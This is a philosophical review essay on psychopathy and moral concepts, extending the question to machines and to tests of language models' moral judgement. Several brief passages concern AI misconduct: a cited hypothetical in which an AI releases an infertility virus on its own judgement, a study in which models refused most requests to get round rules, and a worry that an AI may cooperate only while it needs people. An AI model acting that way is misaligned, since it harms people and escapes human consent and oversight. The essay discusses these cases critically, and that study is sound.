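Victor Kumar's *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016) tries to avoid the stalemate. Kumar thinks both sides have been deciding whether psychopaths make moral judgements by consulting their own theories of motivation. He proposes a neutral test instead:

1. Moral judgement is a natural kind, like water or a biological species. It has a set of features that tend to occur together and that scientists can discover.
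2. So whether psychopaths make moral judgements depends on whether their judgements have those features, whatever internalists or externalists would like to be true.
3. Research on the moral/conventional distinction suggests that the features belong to the concepts people use. They think of moral wrongs as serious, general (wrong in other places too), independent of authority, and objective, which means that if two people disagree about one, at least one of them is mistaken.
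4. The features form a cluster, so a judgement can have some of them, or have them to some degree.
5. Psychopaths' judgements fit the cluster only in part.
6. So their capacity for moral judgement is impaired, but neither fully present nor fully absent.

Kumar calls the results "proto moral judgments", a phrase that Sackris quotes. He infers that psychopaths are not counterexamples to internalism, since a counterexample would have to make full moral judgements. But he doesn't think this rescues internalism, which in his view can't explain why their judgements are impaired.

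The idea that someone can partly possess a concept is sensible and fits the way children learn. A three-year-old who calls every four-legged animal a dog has grasped something about dogs. Blair's adult patients, if they were sincere, likewise understood that an act can be wrong even when an authority permits it, but they applied this idea too widely.

The claim that psychopaths' judgements only partly fit the cluster is the weak point, because it relies largely on Blair's interviews. If the forced-choice results are right, and high total psychopathy scores do not make people worse at picking out authority-independent wrongs, the claim loses most of its support. Judgements of seriousness don't make up for that loss, since prisoners with high scores condemned deliberate harm as severely as other prisoners did in the study by Young and colleagues. The school interview didn't ask about the other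 two features.

Kumar could keep his method, but his conclusion would change. By his own test, high scorers would seem to have the capacity for moral judgement, and any who were rational and completely unmoved would be counterexamples to internalism. Because Kumar's test concerns how people themselves think of wrongs, a defender could borrow Levy's objection that the prisoners were predicting other people's views. That would leave open whether high scorers have the capacity, but it would not show any impairment. Even Kumar's original conclusion is weaker than the claim in the third step that the concept is missing.

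### Feeling and reason

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan list Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols among those who have cited psychopathy in support of this view, but Prinz and Nichols give emotion different roles.

Prinz argues that emotion is part of moral concepts. On his view, to think that stealing is wrong is to be disposed to feel guilty if you steal and angry if someone else does. So he writes that psychopaths "do not possess moral concepts", or at least that theirs are fundamentally different from ours. If he is right, the third step follows almost immediately from a lack of the relevant feelings. But it would be circular to cite psychopathy as support for his view and then use that view to show that people with high psychopathy scores lack moral concepts.

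Prinz's theory also fits badly with the second step. He has argued elsewhere that empathy is not necessary for morality, and the emotions he considers essential include anger. High scorers do not lack anger, since one item on the checklist is poor behavioural controls. A high scorer who is furious when his partner in a robbery cheats him may feel something like the disapproval Prinz describes, at least when he is the victim. The best evidence of a deficit concerns responses to other people's distress, so on Prinz's theory the deficit might make a person's moral concept one-sided without removing it.

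Nichols argues that ordinary moral judgement requires emotion, but that emotion is not part of what "wrong" means. In his view, people learn rules against harming others, and a separate emotional system makes those rules seem special. Someone with a weak emotional system could know all the rules and still treat them like rules of etiquette. This is consistent with the students' verdict that the criminal understood that hurting people is wrong.

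Rationalists attribute psychopaths' moral deficits to faulty reasoning rather than missing emotion. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, concludes that rationalists can explain these deficits as well as sentimentalists can, and Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, finds the evidence compatible with rationalism. If either is right, someone could accept that people who score high on psychopathy measures lack moral concepts but deny that missing emotion is the cause.

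In *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, Zarpentine takes the opposite view of psychopaths' rationality and uses psychopathy to argue against rationalists like Smith. Rationalists may claim that a moral requirement is, by definition, a requirement of reason, and that such requirements exist. If high scorers reason properly and remain unmoved by moral requirements, the second claim is doubtful. A rationalist who keeps the definition must then conclude that there are no substantial moral truths, which is a good reason to doubt the definition. Maibom would deny that high scorers reason properly, so the argument depends heavily on how impulsive or careless someone can be and still count as rational.

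Many high scorers disregard their own future as well as other people's welfare. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, suggests a common cause, since prudence and altruism both depend on vividly imagining how someone would feel in circumstances that aren't present. But nobody infers that a man who bets his rent money lacks the concept of being homeless. By the same reasoning, a high scorer's disregard for his victim doesn't show that he fails to understand that he is doing wrong.

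### Denham on moral perception

Denham gives the most detailed account of what a person might miss by learning morality only from rules. The account develops Iris Murdoch's idea that moral understanding is a kind of attentive seeing.

Some people with damage to the right side of the brain can see the lines and colours of a painting but can't see them as a picture of anything. Denham imagines giving such a person an enormous rule book that lists the shapes of familiar objects as coordinates on a grid. With enough patience, the person could work out that a still life depicts apples, but still wouldn't see apples in it. Similarly, a person who can't hear that a chord is harmonious could learn which combinations of notes to call harmonious.

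Denham thinks moral qualities such as cruelty and kindness are patterns of this sort, made up of people's needs, fears and hopes. Someone makes a "basic" moral judgement by responding to those directly, and a "rule-book" judgement by inferring that an act is cruel from some other description of it. Young children pass through a rule-book stage, in which they judge an act naughty because it annoys Mummy or makes the baby cry. Denham thinks psychopaths mostly stay at this stage. They can tell that someone is suffering, but don't represent the suffering as it is for the sufferer, with its urgent wish for relief. Denham calls this "distress egocentrism".

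This makes basic judgements motivating by definition, because a judgement counts as basic only if it comes from a response that already moves the person. Denham's substantial claim is that nobody fully understands moral requirements without being able to make some basic judgements. The evidence includes Blair's interviews and findings that high scorers have difficulty recognising fear and sadness, but neither has proved very reliable. High scorers also respond strongly when they imagine themselves in pain, and they respond more than usual to others when asked to empathise. They may therefore be able to make basic judgements but seldom do so.

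The picture example suggests that the man with the rule book lacks a skill more than a concept. He knows what it is for a painting to depict apples, which is why he can check whether this one does. Denham also allows that very general moral properties, such as right and wrong, may not be patterns of this kind. The account is most convincing for words like "cruel" and "kind", but the third step is about "wrong".

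### Levy's argument from content

Levy argues that how much we should blame psychopaths depends on the content of their actions, meaning what they intend and which facts they know about and consider potentially relevant. An action has the most moral content when the agent responds to a moral reason, less when the agent is aware of the reason but disregards it, and least when the agent doesn't register the reason at all.

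Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who ignores the rule that everyone must help to hunt down runaways. We wouldn't blame the psychopath, because the rule is not a genuine moral rule. But according to Levy, a genuine rule against assault looks no different to the psychopath, so we should blame him much less than usual for breaking that too. An obvious difficulty is that the psychopath can see a difference between the cases, since he knows that assault hurts someone and that staying at home during the hunt doesn't. Levy replies, in effect, that the psychopath knows about the pain but doesn't recognise it as a distinctively moral reason. This reply is about grasping why wrongness matters, and it depends on the same disputed evidence as the other arguments.

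Levy's second argument is about a different concept, that of a person. Persons have plans, and killing one cuts those plans short. Levy thinks that to understand this, someone needs to be good at mental time travel, which is reliving one's past and imagining one's future from the inside. Some psychopaths seem bad at it. One prisoner planned careers in cooking, surgery, flying and architecture but wasn't qualified for any of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy infers that such men can intend to hurt a person but can't intend the harm that only a person can suffer.

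One of Levy's own examples suggests otherwise. He mentions a man who conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women, and said the women had got their money's worth. To win someone's trust over weeks, a con man has to know what she hopes for and what she fears will happen to her. He uses her plans to manipulate her, but he can hardly do that without noticing that she has plans. Levy accepts that his argument may apply only to less capable psychopaths, and that mental time travel may be a matter of degree. He also intends the argument to work whether or not psychopaths have acquired moral concepts, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't directly support the third step.

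### Borrowing a concept from other people

People often get concepts by relying on other people's usage, which the inverted commas reply treats as a sign that a concept is missing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that "elm" still referred to elms when he said it, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell. He wasn't talking about "whatever people call elms". A high scorer who has learned "wrong" from others, and means to use it as they do, might have the concept in the same way.

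Finlay thinks that psychopaths' moral judgements are deferential, meaning that they rely on ordinary people's view of what counts as a reason. His evidence is that their verdicts are close to other people's, while their behaviour suggests that they give no weight to other people's welfare or even to the rules they cite. He also argues that psychopaths don't fully understand other people's feelings. Someone who understood those feelings without sharing them should be able to predict other people's moral judgements and the reasons behind them, but Finlay assumes, for the sake of argument, that psychopaths make mistakes about both. If the forced-choice results are right, his reasoning instead supports the conclusion that high scorers understand the relevant feelings well enough.

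Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, similarly distinguishes "second-order" judgements, which are strategic statements based on knowledge of local norms, from "first-order" judgements, which express a person's real attitudes. He proposes identifying first-order judgements mainly from how people typically behave. Behaviour is useful evidence about someone who lies a lot, but it can't be the main test of moral judgement in general. Many people who eat meat think they shouldn't, and it would be inaccurate to say that they really judge eating meat to be fine.

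An interviewer could look for differences between people who have borrowed a moral concept and people who only use the word in inverted commas. Someone who uses "wrong" to mean only "what people here call wrong" can't coherently say that everyone here calls something wrong and is mistaken. Someone who has borrowed the concept can say this, just as Putnam could have wondered whether the local experts had misidentified a tree. Researchers could ask high scorers whether a whole society could be wrong about slavery, and then whether their own society might be wrong about something now. Clever participants could copy an answer about slavery, so the second question would be more revealing, especially if they had to argue for an example of their own.

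Borrowing a moral concept from others has limits. Putnam could ask a botanist, but people disagree about who the moral experts are. Also, someone who correctly believes that an act is wrong, but only because others say so, seems to lack something, most naturally described as a grasp of why it is wrong.

### What each author thinks is missing

Different papers often use "moral understanding" or "moral judgement" for different items on the list of four. The table gives the main deficit each paper attributes to people with high psychopathy scores.

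| Author | What is missing | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | The concept, if they are rational and wholly unmoved | Correct use of the word |
| Kumar | Part of the concept | The rest of it |
| Prinz | The concept, because feeling is part of it | Correct use, up to a point |
| Nichols | The feeling that makes moral rules special | Knowledge of the rules |
| Maibom and Kennett | Proper responsiveness to reasons | Knowledge of what others condemn |
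| Denham | A direct grasp of why suffering matters | Judgements worked out from rules |
| Levy | Belief in moral rules about harm, and a full grasp of what a person is | Knowledge of the rules, and perhaps other parts of morality |
| Finlay | Some understanding of emotions, and so of the reasons based on them | Judgements that defer to other people |
| Sinnott-Armstrong | Appreciation of wrongness | The ability to state moral rules |

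Only Smith's and Prinz's theories imply that a lack of motivation or feeling could by itself mean that someone lacks a moral concept. Neither theory is widely enough accepted to support the third step, and both would require the lack of motivation or feeling to be nearly total. The evidence suggests that people with high psychopathy scores respond less strongly or less often than others, so even on Prinz's theory most of them would probably have a weaker version of the concept.

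The claim that psychopaths have a poor grasp of why wrongness matters is easier to defend. It fits the finding that people with more psychopathic traits give less weight to harm, and it doesn't require them to be confused about what "wrong" means. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan describe a similar shift among researchers, some of whom have stopped asking whether psychopaths can grasp morality and now study which values they hold. Holding bad values requires the ability to value things, and people who disagree with someone high in psychopathic traits about how much another person's pain matters are usually talking about the same thing.

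## The argument from psychopathy to machines without perceptual grounding

The fourth step of the four-step argument is that a machine without perceptual grounding lacks the moral concept, just as people with high psychopathy scores supposedly do. This analogy works only if the machine lacks the same thing as those people, and if the lack would have the same effect in a machine. Schmidtke and Coelho, whose main subject is a formal language called Context Logic, give the most detailed version of the argument, but it has trouble meeting either condition.

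### From sentences to something like an image

Schmidtke and Coelho want sentences to produce a rough picture of what they describe. In ordinary formal logic, a sentence about a red apple is true or false, but nothing in the logic looks like an apple. In Schmidtke and Coelho's logic, basic statements have the form "one thing is part of another in some respect". This form also covers comparisons such as "no healthier than", which obeys the same rules as "part of". For example, if Ann is no healthier than Bob, and Bob is no healthier than Cass, then Ann is no healthier than Cass.

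A program can turn such statements into positions on a scale:

1. It gives "Ann", "Bob", "Cass" and "health" each a random string of 10,000 ones and zeros.
2. For "Ann is no healthier than Bob", it deletes every position where "Ann" and "health" both have a one and "Bob" has a zero. It does the same for Bob and Cass.
3. It looks at the remaining positions where "health" has a one, and counts how many of them also have a one for each person.

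On average, 2,500 positions remain at the third step. In about 625 of them Ann has a 1, Bob has a 1 in 1,250, and Cass has a 1 in 1,875. The sentences gave only the order of the three people, but the counts put them a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along a scale. If the program does this for "north of" and "east of" together, it gets a rough map.

### Harm, death and the trolley

Anyone the sentences don't mention lands near the middle of the scale, which therefore serves as the average. To place someone above or below it, the program compares them with a new random string, and it combines two such strings to express "somewhat" or "very". Applied to health, the method gives roughly these positions, though Schmidtke and Coelho don't list them:

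| Description | Position on the health scale |
|---|---|
| Dead | 0% |
| Very unhealthy | 20% |
| Unhealthy | 33% |
| Not mentioned | 50% |
| Somewhat healthy | 57% |
| Healthy | 67% |
| Very healthy | 80% |

Verbs describe movements on this scale. Killing someone means moving them to zero. Harming them means moving them down by any amount, so a very fit person can be harmed and still be healthier than average. Healing them means raising them from below average to average.

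Schmidtke and Coelho connect this scale to morality through pain, which they treat as the sensation of losing health. Social animals see whoever causes pain as an enemy and whoever relieves it as a friend, and "evil" and "good" build on those reactions. A system that reads the trolley problem would therefore place itself lower on a moral scale after either choice, since both kill someone. Its disgust with itself would depend on how far the choice falls below the average.

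Suppose, using invented figures, that average conduct scores 50, that killing one person would put the system at 30, and that killing five would put it at 10. The distances from the average are 20 and 40, so killing five should produce more disgust. Now suppose the system has seen so much brutality that its average has dropped to 35. It still prefers killing one person to killing five, but killing one is now only 5 below the average and should produce little disgust. Schmidtke and Coelho accept this effect and compare it to the way a small car looks normal where most cars are small. The effect is awkward for a moral scale, because a system that measures wrongness from the average can never conclude that average conduct is wrong. It would treat keeping slaves as normal in a society where most landowners kept them.

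The design uses the same counting method for health, size and distance north, and its most important omission is that nothing in it makes low health worse than being far south. Schmidtke and Coelho write that the system will feel bad if harming others produces an unpleasant experience in it, but they don't explain how to build a system in which it does. Their video demonstration turns the trolley text into a series of images of where things are, but doesn't extend to pain or disgust.

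### Psychopathy, autism and self-driving cars

Schmidtke and Coelho use psychopathy to argue that perceptual grounding matters. They write that people with psychopathy understand what others think and want but harm them because they do not share their feelings, while autistic people have trouble understanding others' thoughts but behave with care because they do share their feelings. If that is right, feeling for others does more to prevent harm than understanding them does. Schmidtke and Coelho suggest that a harmless machine should follow the autistic pattern, and propose grounding "evil" in disgust and in pain felt through empathy.

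They then consider self-driving cars, which might have ethical rules written in ordinary logic, with no image-like meaning behind the words. They conclude that such cars are "likely to exhibit anti-social behavior similar to that of humans with impaired grounding".

The problem with this argument is that people with psychopathy see and hear normally. A man with a PCL-R score of 35 can link "hit", "cry" and "blood" to things he has seen, just as anyone else can. If he lacks a moral concept, the cause can't be a lack of perceptual grounding. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* also gives an emotional explanation, not a perceptual one. So psychopathy could show at most that moral concepts need affective grounding.

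Schmidtke and Coelho could reply that they count pain and disgust among the senses. This would close the gap in their argument, but it would change the conclusion to say that the car's problem is having nothing like pain or disgust, which a better internal picture of the road would not fix. They seem to accept that perception doesn't guarantee compassion, because they end by warning that large AI systems may have far more perception than compassion.

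A fairer human test of the perceptual claim would involve people who lack a sense. Everyone assumes that people born blind understand what is wrong with hitting, but they have other senses, so their case doesn't show that a machine with no senses could understand it too. Psychologists can say very little about that, since no human learns to talk without any senses.

A self-driving car is an odd example of a system without perceptual grounding, because to follow a rule against hitting pedestrians, it has to recognise them through its cameras and other sensors. If it can't recognise them, it will hit them for the same reason that a considerate driver might hit someone in thick fog.

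### The evidence they cite

Even if the claim is only about affective grounding, the evidence for it is weaker than Schmidtke and Coelho suggest. They present the emotional deficit and its effects on behaviour as settled, although Levy calls the account based on the moral/conventional task "highly controversial". They cite Blair's 1995 study when they write that such deficits lead people to harm others and even to a life of crime, but the patients' answers to school stories in that study can't show why anyone commits crimes. Schmidtke and Coelho also cite the brain-imaging study by Decety and colleagues when they describe people with psychopathy as "severely impaired" at imagining another person's feelings. The correlations in that study were too weak to support that description.

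Schmidtke and Coelho's use of *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* is stranger. They cite it to support the expectation that people with psychopathy feel less disgust, but it reports the forced-choice study, in which prisoners sorted wrongs. They don't mention its null result for total psychopathy scores, which is some of the best evidence against the idea that high scorers have defective moral concepts.

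Disgust is a doubtful foundation for two other reasons. They cite a master's thesis for the claim that it restrains people from aggression and wrongdoing. And Blair and colleagues, whose theory they otherwise rely on, suggested that moral judgements based on disgust may be intact in psychopathy. If so, a machine that grounded "evil" in disgust would copy something that people who score high on psychopathy already have.

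The autism half of the contrast has problems too. The evidence on affective empathy in autism is mixed, and one of the main papers they cite for it, on an "empathy imbalance" in autism, is theoretical, according to its title. They also cite Zalla and colleagues to show that autistic adults respond to disgusting situations. The adults in that study did, but they often explained moral wrongs by citing rules. If autistic adults are a model for machines, they are at least as good a model for a machine that follows explicit rules.

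Schmidtke and Coelho raise one difficulty themselves. Some researchers expect both autistic people and people with psychopathy to be unusually willing to sacrifice one person to save several, though for different reasons. A machine built on the autistic pattern might therefore give the same answers to trolley problems as one built on the psychopathic pattern.

### Systems built differently

Even a well-established human deficit might predict little about a machine. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio, 2021) makes the comparison bluntly: "All machines by default are psychopaths." If lacking empathy and remorse were enough, a kettle would be a psychopath too. A generous rater might give it all 8 points for the affective facet of the PCL-R, but it would score nothing for lying, impulsivity or a criminal record, and would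 fall far short of 30, the usual cutoff for psychopathy.

A lack of concern for others doesn't harm anyone by itself. A kettle has no such concern, and that doesn't make it dangerous. People with high psychopathy scores also want money, sex, status and excitement, and get angry when others stand in their way. Concern for others would restrain those desires. A machine without concern is dangerous in the same way only if its goals conflict with people's interests, and its goals depend on how people build and train it.

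Gonier and colleagues give an example of how this could go wrong. An AI calculates that population growth gives humanity a 60% chance of extinction, so it releases a virus that makes half of all people infertile. They think empathy would help prevent such plans. It might, but the AI in the example is also powerful, has a single goal and has no duty to ask anyone's permission. A compassionate official who feared extinction might be tempted by the same plan, and requiring consent would stop both.

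A machine can also do without feelings what people do because of them. Someone holds a lift door because they don't want it to close on a stranger's arm. Many lifts do the same job with a light beam across the doorway, which works because engineers anticipated the danger. Feeling may be more useful in situations nobody planned for, such as when a passenger's scarf is caught in the door. The analogy with psychopathy has some force here, since a machine needs some way to notice that an unfamiliar event is bad for someone, but it doesn't follow that the machine must feel bad about it.

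Schmidtke and Coelho's warning about large systems also depends on a particular design. Their method needs enough random positions to cover every combination of terms. With nine terms there are 512 combinations, and each occurs about 20 times in 10,000 positions. With 20 terms there are over a million combinations, so most never occur. They infer that perception will scale easily to larger systems while empathy will not. This may be true of systems that use their method for empathy, but other systems could use a different method.

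### Other proposals for grounding

Two other proposals address more directly what a machine would need. Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, start from perceptual symbols, which are stored states of a machine's sensors and moving parts. The word "horse" gets its meaning by calling up the sights and sounds that occurred with horses. The machine learns "ethical" from examples people give it of situations paired with acceptable responses. It looks for the most general rule that accounts for all the examples, then treats that rule as part of every goal.

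The school stories show why this is hard. Suppose the machine learns that hitting someone and taking someone's bag are wrong, and that drawing a picture is fine. Both wrong acts hurt or upset someone and break a rule, so "wrong if it hurts or upsets someone" and "wrong if the teacher forbids it" both fit the examples, and neither is more general. The machine needs a case that separates them, such as hitting with the teacher's permission. Bennett and Maruyama recognise that learning the right rule depends on whether the examples are representative, but they set that problem aside.

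They also define the target as whatever most people in some population would consider ethical. A machine that learned only this would use "wrong" in the inverted-commas sense, to mean what most people consider wrong, so it could not coherently think that the majority was mistaken.

Perceptual symbols alone do not give the machine empathy. For that, Bennett and Maruyama propose "mirror symbols", which are active both when the machine experiences something and when it sees someone else experience it. A machine that saw a person suffer would recall its own suffering and infer that the person wanted it to stop. The machine would therefore need something like pain, in the form of a built-in score that it tries to keep low. They admit that making such a score resemble human pain looks very difficult, but add that a machine without one could still learn what hurts people from their reactions, provided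 that those reactions mattered to its goals. So on their account, a machine could learn a good deal about suffering through perception, but its goals would determine whether it acted on that knowledge.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, begin with the body instead. Their robot would have a simulated physiology, with internal variables and hormones that make some states good for it and others bad. It would have four basic emotions, which combine into a single value:

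value = hope − fear + relief − frustration

In the main example, the robot sees one person hit another, who cries out. The robot identifies who caused the pain and lowers the value it gives to hitting, as if it had hit someone itself and got a bad result. This is close to an engineering version of Blair's theory.

Such a robot might do well on the moral/conventional task. A victim's cry would lower the value it assigns to hitting, whether or not a teacher had allowed it. The robot would also learn to avoid talking in class, because the teacher's anger is unpleasant too. Since it can learn a separate value for each act in each situation, it could learn that talking is fine when the teacher permits it. But if it learned only one value for each act, it might condemn talking even with permission, as Blair's patients did.

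Balkenius and colleagues outline this design but don't test it. They concede that the robot, which has no language, would struggle to learn why an upside-down flag outrages people, and that its morality would depend on the company it kept in its "formative years". They also mention an experiment in which young children who watched someone attack a doll became more likely to attack it themselves. A robot that learns by watching might do the same, particularly if the attacker seemed to enjoy it.

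Both proposals treat feeling, or some substitute for it, as an addition to perception, and neither gives any reason to think that better perception would produce concern for others.

### AI agents as "amoral calculators"

The comparison matters to lawyers because courts have to decide whom to hold responsible. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (2025), the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi describes both AI agents and some psychopaths as "amoral calculators" that choose effective means to their goals but have no guilt, compassion or other moral emotions. She is referring to "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but aren't impulsive and don't lead chaotic lives.

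Nerantzi acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Psychopaths are conscious and can suffer, and they lack moral emotions because something has gone wrong. Nerantzi thinks AI agents lack these emotions too, since there is no good evidence that they feel anything. Both are "in touch" with their surroundings, psychopaths through their senses and AI agents through sensors, so this version of the analogy doesn't depend on a lack of perception.

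The description of psychopathy is less reliable. Nerantzi writes that psychopaths treat all wrongs as conventional, which is roughly the opposite of what Blair found in his adult patients. Much of the evidence also comes from prisoners, many of them impulsive, whereas the argument compares machines with people who plan well and stay out of trouble.

These problems don't defeat the legal argument, because it is about consistency. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes because psychopaths know what they are doing and can reason about it. Most legal writers think AI agents can't be responsible, partly because these agents have no moral emotions. If that is a good reason to excuse a machine, it seems to be a reason to excuse a callous human too. If it isn't, a lack of moral emotion isn't enough to exempt AI agents from criminal law. Someone could still treat the two differently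 for another reason, for example that punishment means nothing to a thing that can't suffer.

People who would hold psychopaths responsible tend to think that legal responsibility should depend on whether someone can follow the law, not on whether they do so out of sympathy. This view has little bearing on moral concepts, but it suggests that people might reasonably want a machine to be able to follow rules, whether or not it has sympathy.

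### Reliability without feeling

The philosopher Peter Railton defends a similar standard for machines in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He asks how a machine could become sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning that it reliably detects features such as harm and unfairness and responds to them appropriately. He thinks this requires neither emotions nor conscious experience. A machine could work out what others feel and want from their behaviour, and give those wants weight for their own sake when it compares possible actions.

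Railton uses translation as an analogy. A good translator renders "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than "the snows of previous years". Perhaps nobody fully understands the line without a pang of nostalgia, but a machine could learn to choose the better translation without feeling one. Railton also points out that people already make agreements with governments and companies, which have no feelings of their own. This comparison is less convincing, because the people who run a company do have feelings, and one of them may refuse to do something cruel.

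Railton supports his account with informal polls of his students. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon a large man onto the track, where it will hit him and stop. Between 60% and 70% of the students say you shouldn't beckon. In another, you wave the five workers out of the way, knowing that someone else will see the gesture and step in front of the trolley. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. Neither case involves using force on anyone, so a simple aversion to violence can't explain the difference. The students would trust a roommate less for beckoning but not for waving, so Railton suggests that they judge partly by imagining what sort of person would do such a thing. If moral intuition relies on models of people and situations, a machine might learn such models too.

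The students seem to judge cars differently. Railton asked whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill its passenger. Approval of swerving rose from 35% to 65% over several years. He suspects that students gradually stopped thinking of the car as a person with a character and started thinking about which general rule would be best. Railton calls the classroom polls only suggestive, but this one fits the idea that people can care more about what a car does than about what it feels.

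Unlike Schmidtke and Coelho, Railton uses psychopathy to suggest that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence develop together, so that a highly intelligent machine might not easily lose one without damaging the other. He cites evidence that people with psychopathy have poor attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing consequences, even for themselves. But impulsivity raises a PCL-R score, so some of this association follows from how researchers define psychopathy. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but replies that exploiting a community is easier than building one, and that AI research should aim for the second.

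The hard part of Railton's proposal is getting a machine to give enough weight to what other people want. A machine can learn what people want by predicting their behaviour, but a con artist can do the same and still disregard those wants. Evidence suggests that people who score high on psychopathy mostly recognise harm but give it too little weight. A machine could have the same fault even if its perception and understanding were sound. It could also avoid the fault without feeling anything, if its designers found a way to make it weigh harm reliably. Railton hopes that machines will learn to value people by working with them, since people are more useful as partners than as servants, but this gives a machine a reason to cooperate only while it needs their help.

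## Tests of moral concepts and grounding in AI models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. They offer a fairly direct test of the last step of the four-step argument, because many of them have no senses and nobody has shown that any of them has feelings. If moral concepts require perceptual grounding, a model trained only on text should make mistakes with them. Some models do, but little of the evidence links those mistakes to a lack of senses.

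Most of the tests show only whether a model uses the word "wrong" correctly. Fewer show whether it has the concept or understands why harm matters, and very few show whether its judgements affect its behaviour.

### Moral and conventional wrongs

No published study appears to have given a current model the full school interview, including the question about the teacher's permission. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used similar material in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, taking ten transgressions from Aharoni's earlier research on the moral/conventional distinction. Five were moral, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five were conventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4, then a leading model, explained why each act was or wasn't wrong. A sample of 286 American adults compared its explanations with the best of those written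 by 68 students, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

The adults modestly preferred GPT-4's explanations. If made to choose one from each pair, a typical participant would have picked GPT-4's about 57% of the time. They thought whoever wrote GPT-4's explanations was more intelligent and trustworthy than the other writer, but not more compassionate. After learning that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's explanation more often than not. GPT-4 therefore failed the usual kind of Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human.

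This is good evidence of correct use, but it doesn't show much about whether GPT-4 has the concept. Nobody asked it whether the T-shirt would be fine if the family had requested casual clothes, or whether the robbery would be fine if the police had allowed it.

Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get round rules. They combined 19 types of authority with five kinds of reason for breaking a rule, for example that the authority is illegitimate or the rule absurd. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. This looks like the over-classification of Ben, the invented respondent who thinks every rule binds whatever the teacher says.

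But AI companies train models to refuse requests that might be risky, so the refusals could reflect a strict response bias, as the answers of Blair's patients might. In 57.5% of cases the models discussed why the rule shouldn't bind, but they still tended to refuse. A refusal rate therefore can't show that a model fails to see the difference between a good rule and a bad one.

### Changing the harm and keeping the words

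Even a perfect score on the school stories would be hard to interpret. Psychologists have published stories about hitting and talking in class for decades, along with the usual answers and discussions of why people give them, and a model may have been trained on all of this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text.

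One solution is to change a few words of a familiar story in a way that changes the moral facts. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues did this with 30 published scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both. The table gives average ratings for three of the scenarios.

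| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| The same, with an elderly mosquito | +1.22 | −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| The same, to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| The same, for rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

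The average ratings of people and GPT-4o-mini correlated at .99 on the original scenarios and .53 on the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. Llama 3.1 70B and a version of it trained on answers from psychology experiments responded more to the changes but still differed from people.

GPT-4o-mini may have taken "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although it was told that odd wording was not an error. It is also a small model from 2024, and much better ones now exist. The result shows that a model can match people almost perfectly on published stories and still ignore the fact that makes an act wrong, but it doesn't show that language models in general lack moral concepts.

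A high correlation can also hide differences in severity. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how two older OpenAI models compared with 940 people. The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations.

The same method could produce a better version of the moral/conventional task. Take this story, in which velps are an invented fruit:

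Mia eats velps in class. Tom, who sits beside her, can breathe when velps are near, and Mia knows this. The teacher has said that eating in class is allowed.

Changing "can" to "can't" adds a serious harm, and changing "is" to "isn't" removes the permission. Here is how the three invented respondents from the school interview should answer when asked whether it is OK for Mia to eat the velps:

| Version | Anna (typical) | Ben (condemns everything) | Carl (defers to the teacher) |
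|---|---|---|---|
| Tom can't breathe, eating allowed | Not OK | Not OK | OK |
| Tom can't breathe, eating not allowed | Not OK | Not OK | Not OK |
| Tom can breathe, eating allowed | OK | Not OK | OK |
| Tom can breathe, eating not allowed | Not OK | Not OK | Not OK |

A model that reacts only to a story's general look will give the same answer all four times. To answer like Anna, it has to use both the harm and the permission, without treating the permission as cancelling the harm. Researchers would need hundreds of such stories with different acts and injuries. The harmless version should contain the negative word in half of them, since a model could otherwise pass by condemning any story with "can't" in it.

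If a model answered like Anna across hundreds of new stories, that would be evidence that it had the concept and some grasp of why harm matters, but it would not show that the model cared about Tom.

### Distractions and missing considerations

A model with a moral concept should also ignore morally irrelevant details. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories, such as ones about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before unrelated moral choices. Some of the choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run driver. Unpleasant stories made a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% less likely on average to choose the right action in the easy cases. Pleasant and neutral stories also made it less likely to choose correctly, which suggests that extra text of any kind disrupted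 its choices. GPT-4.1, a larger model, showed no significant change in its judgements of other people's behaviour.

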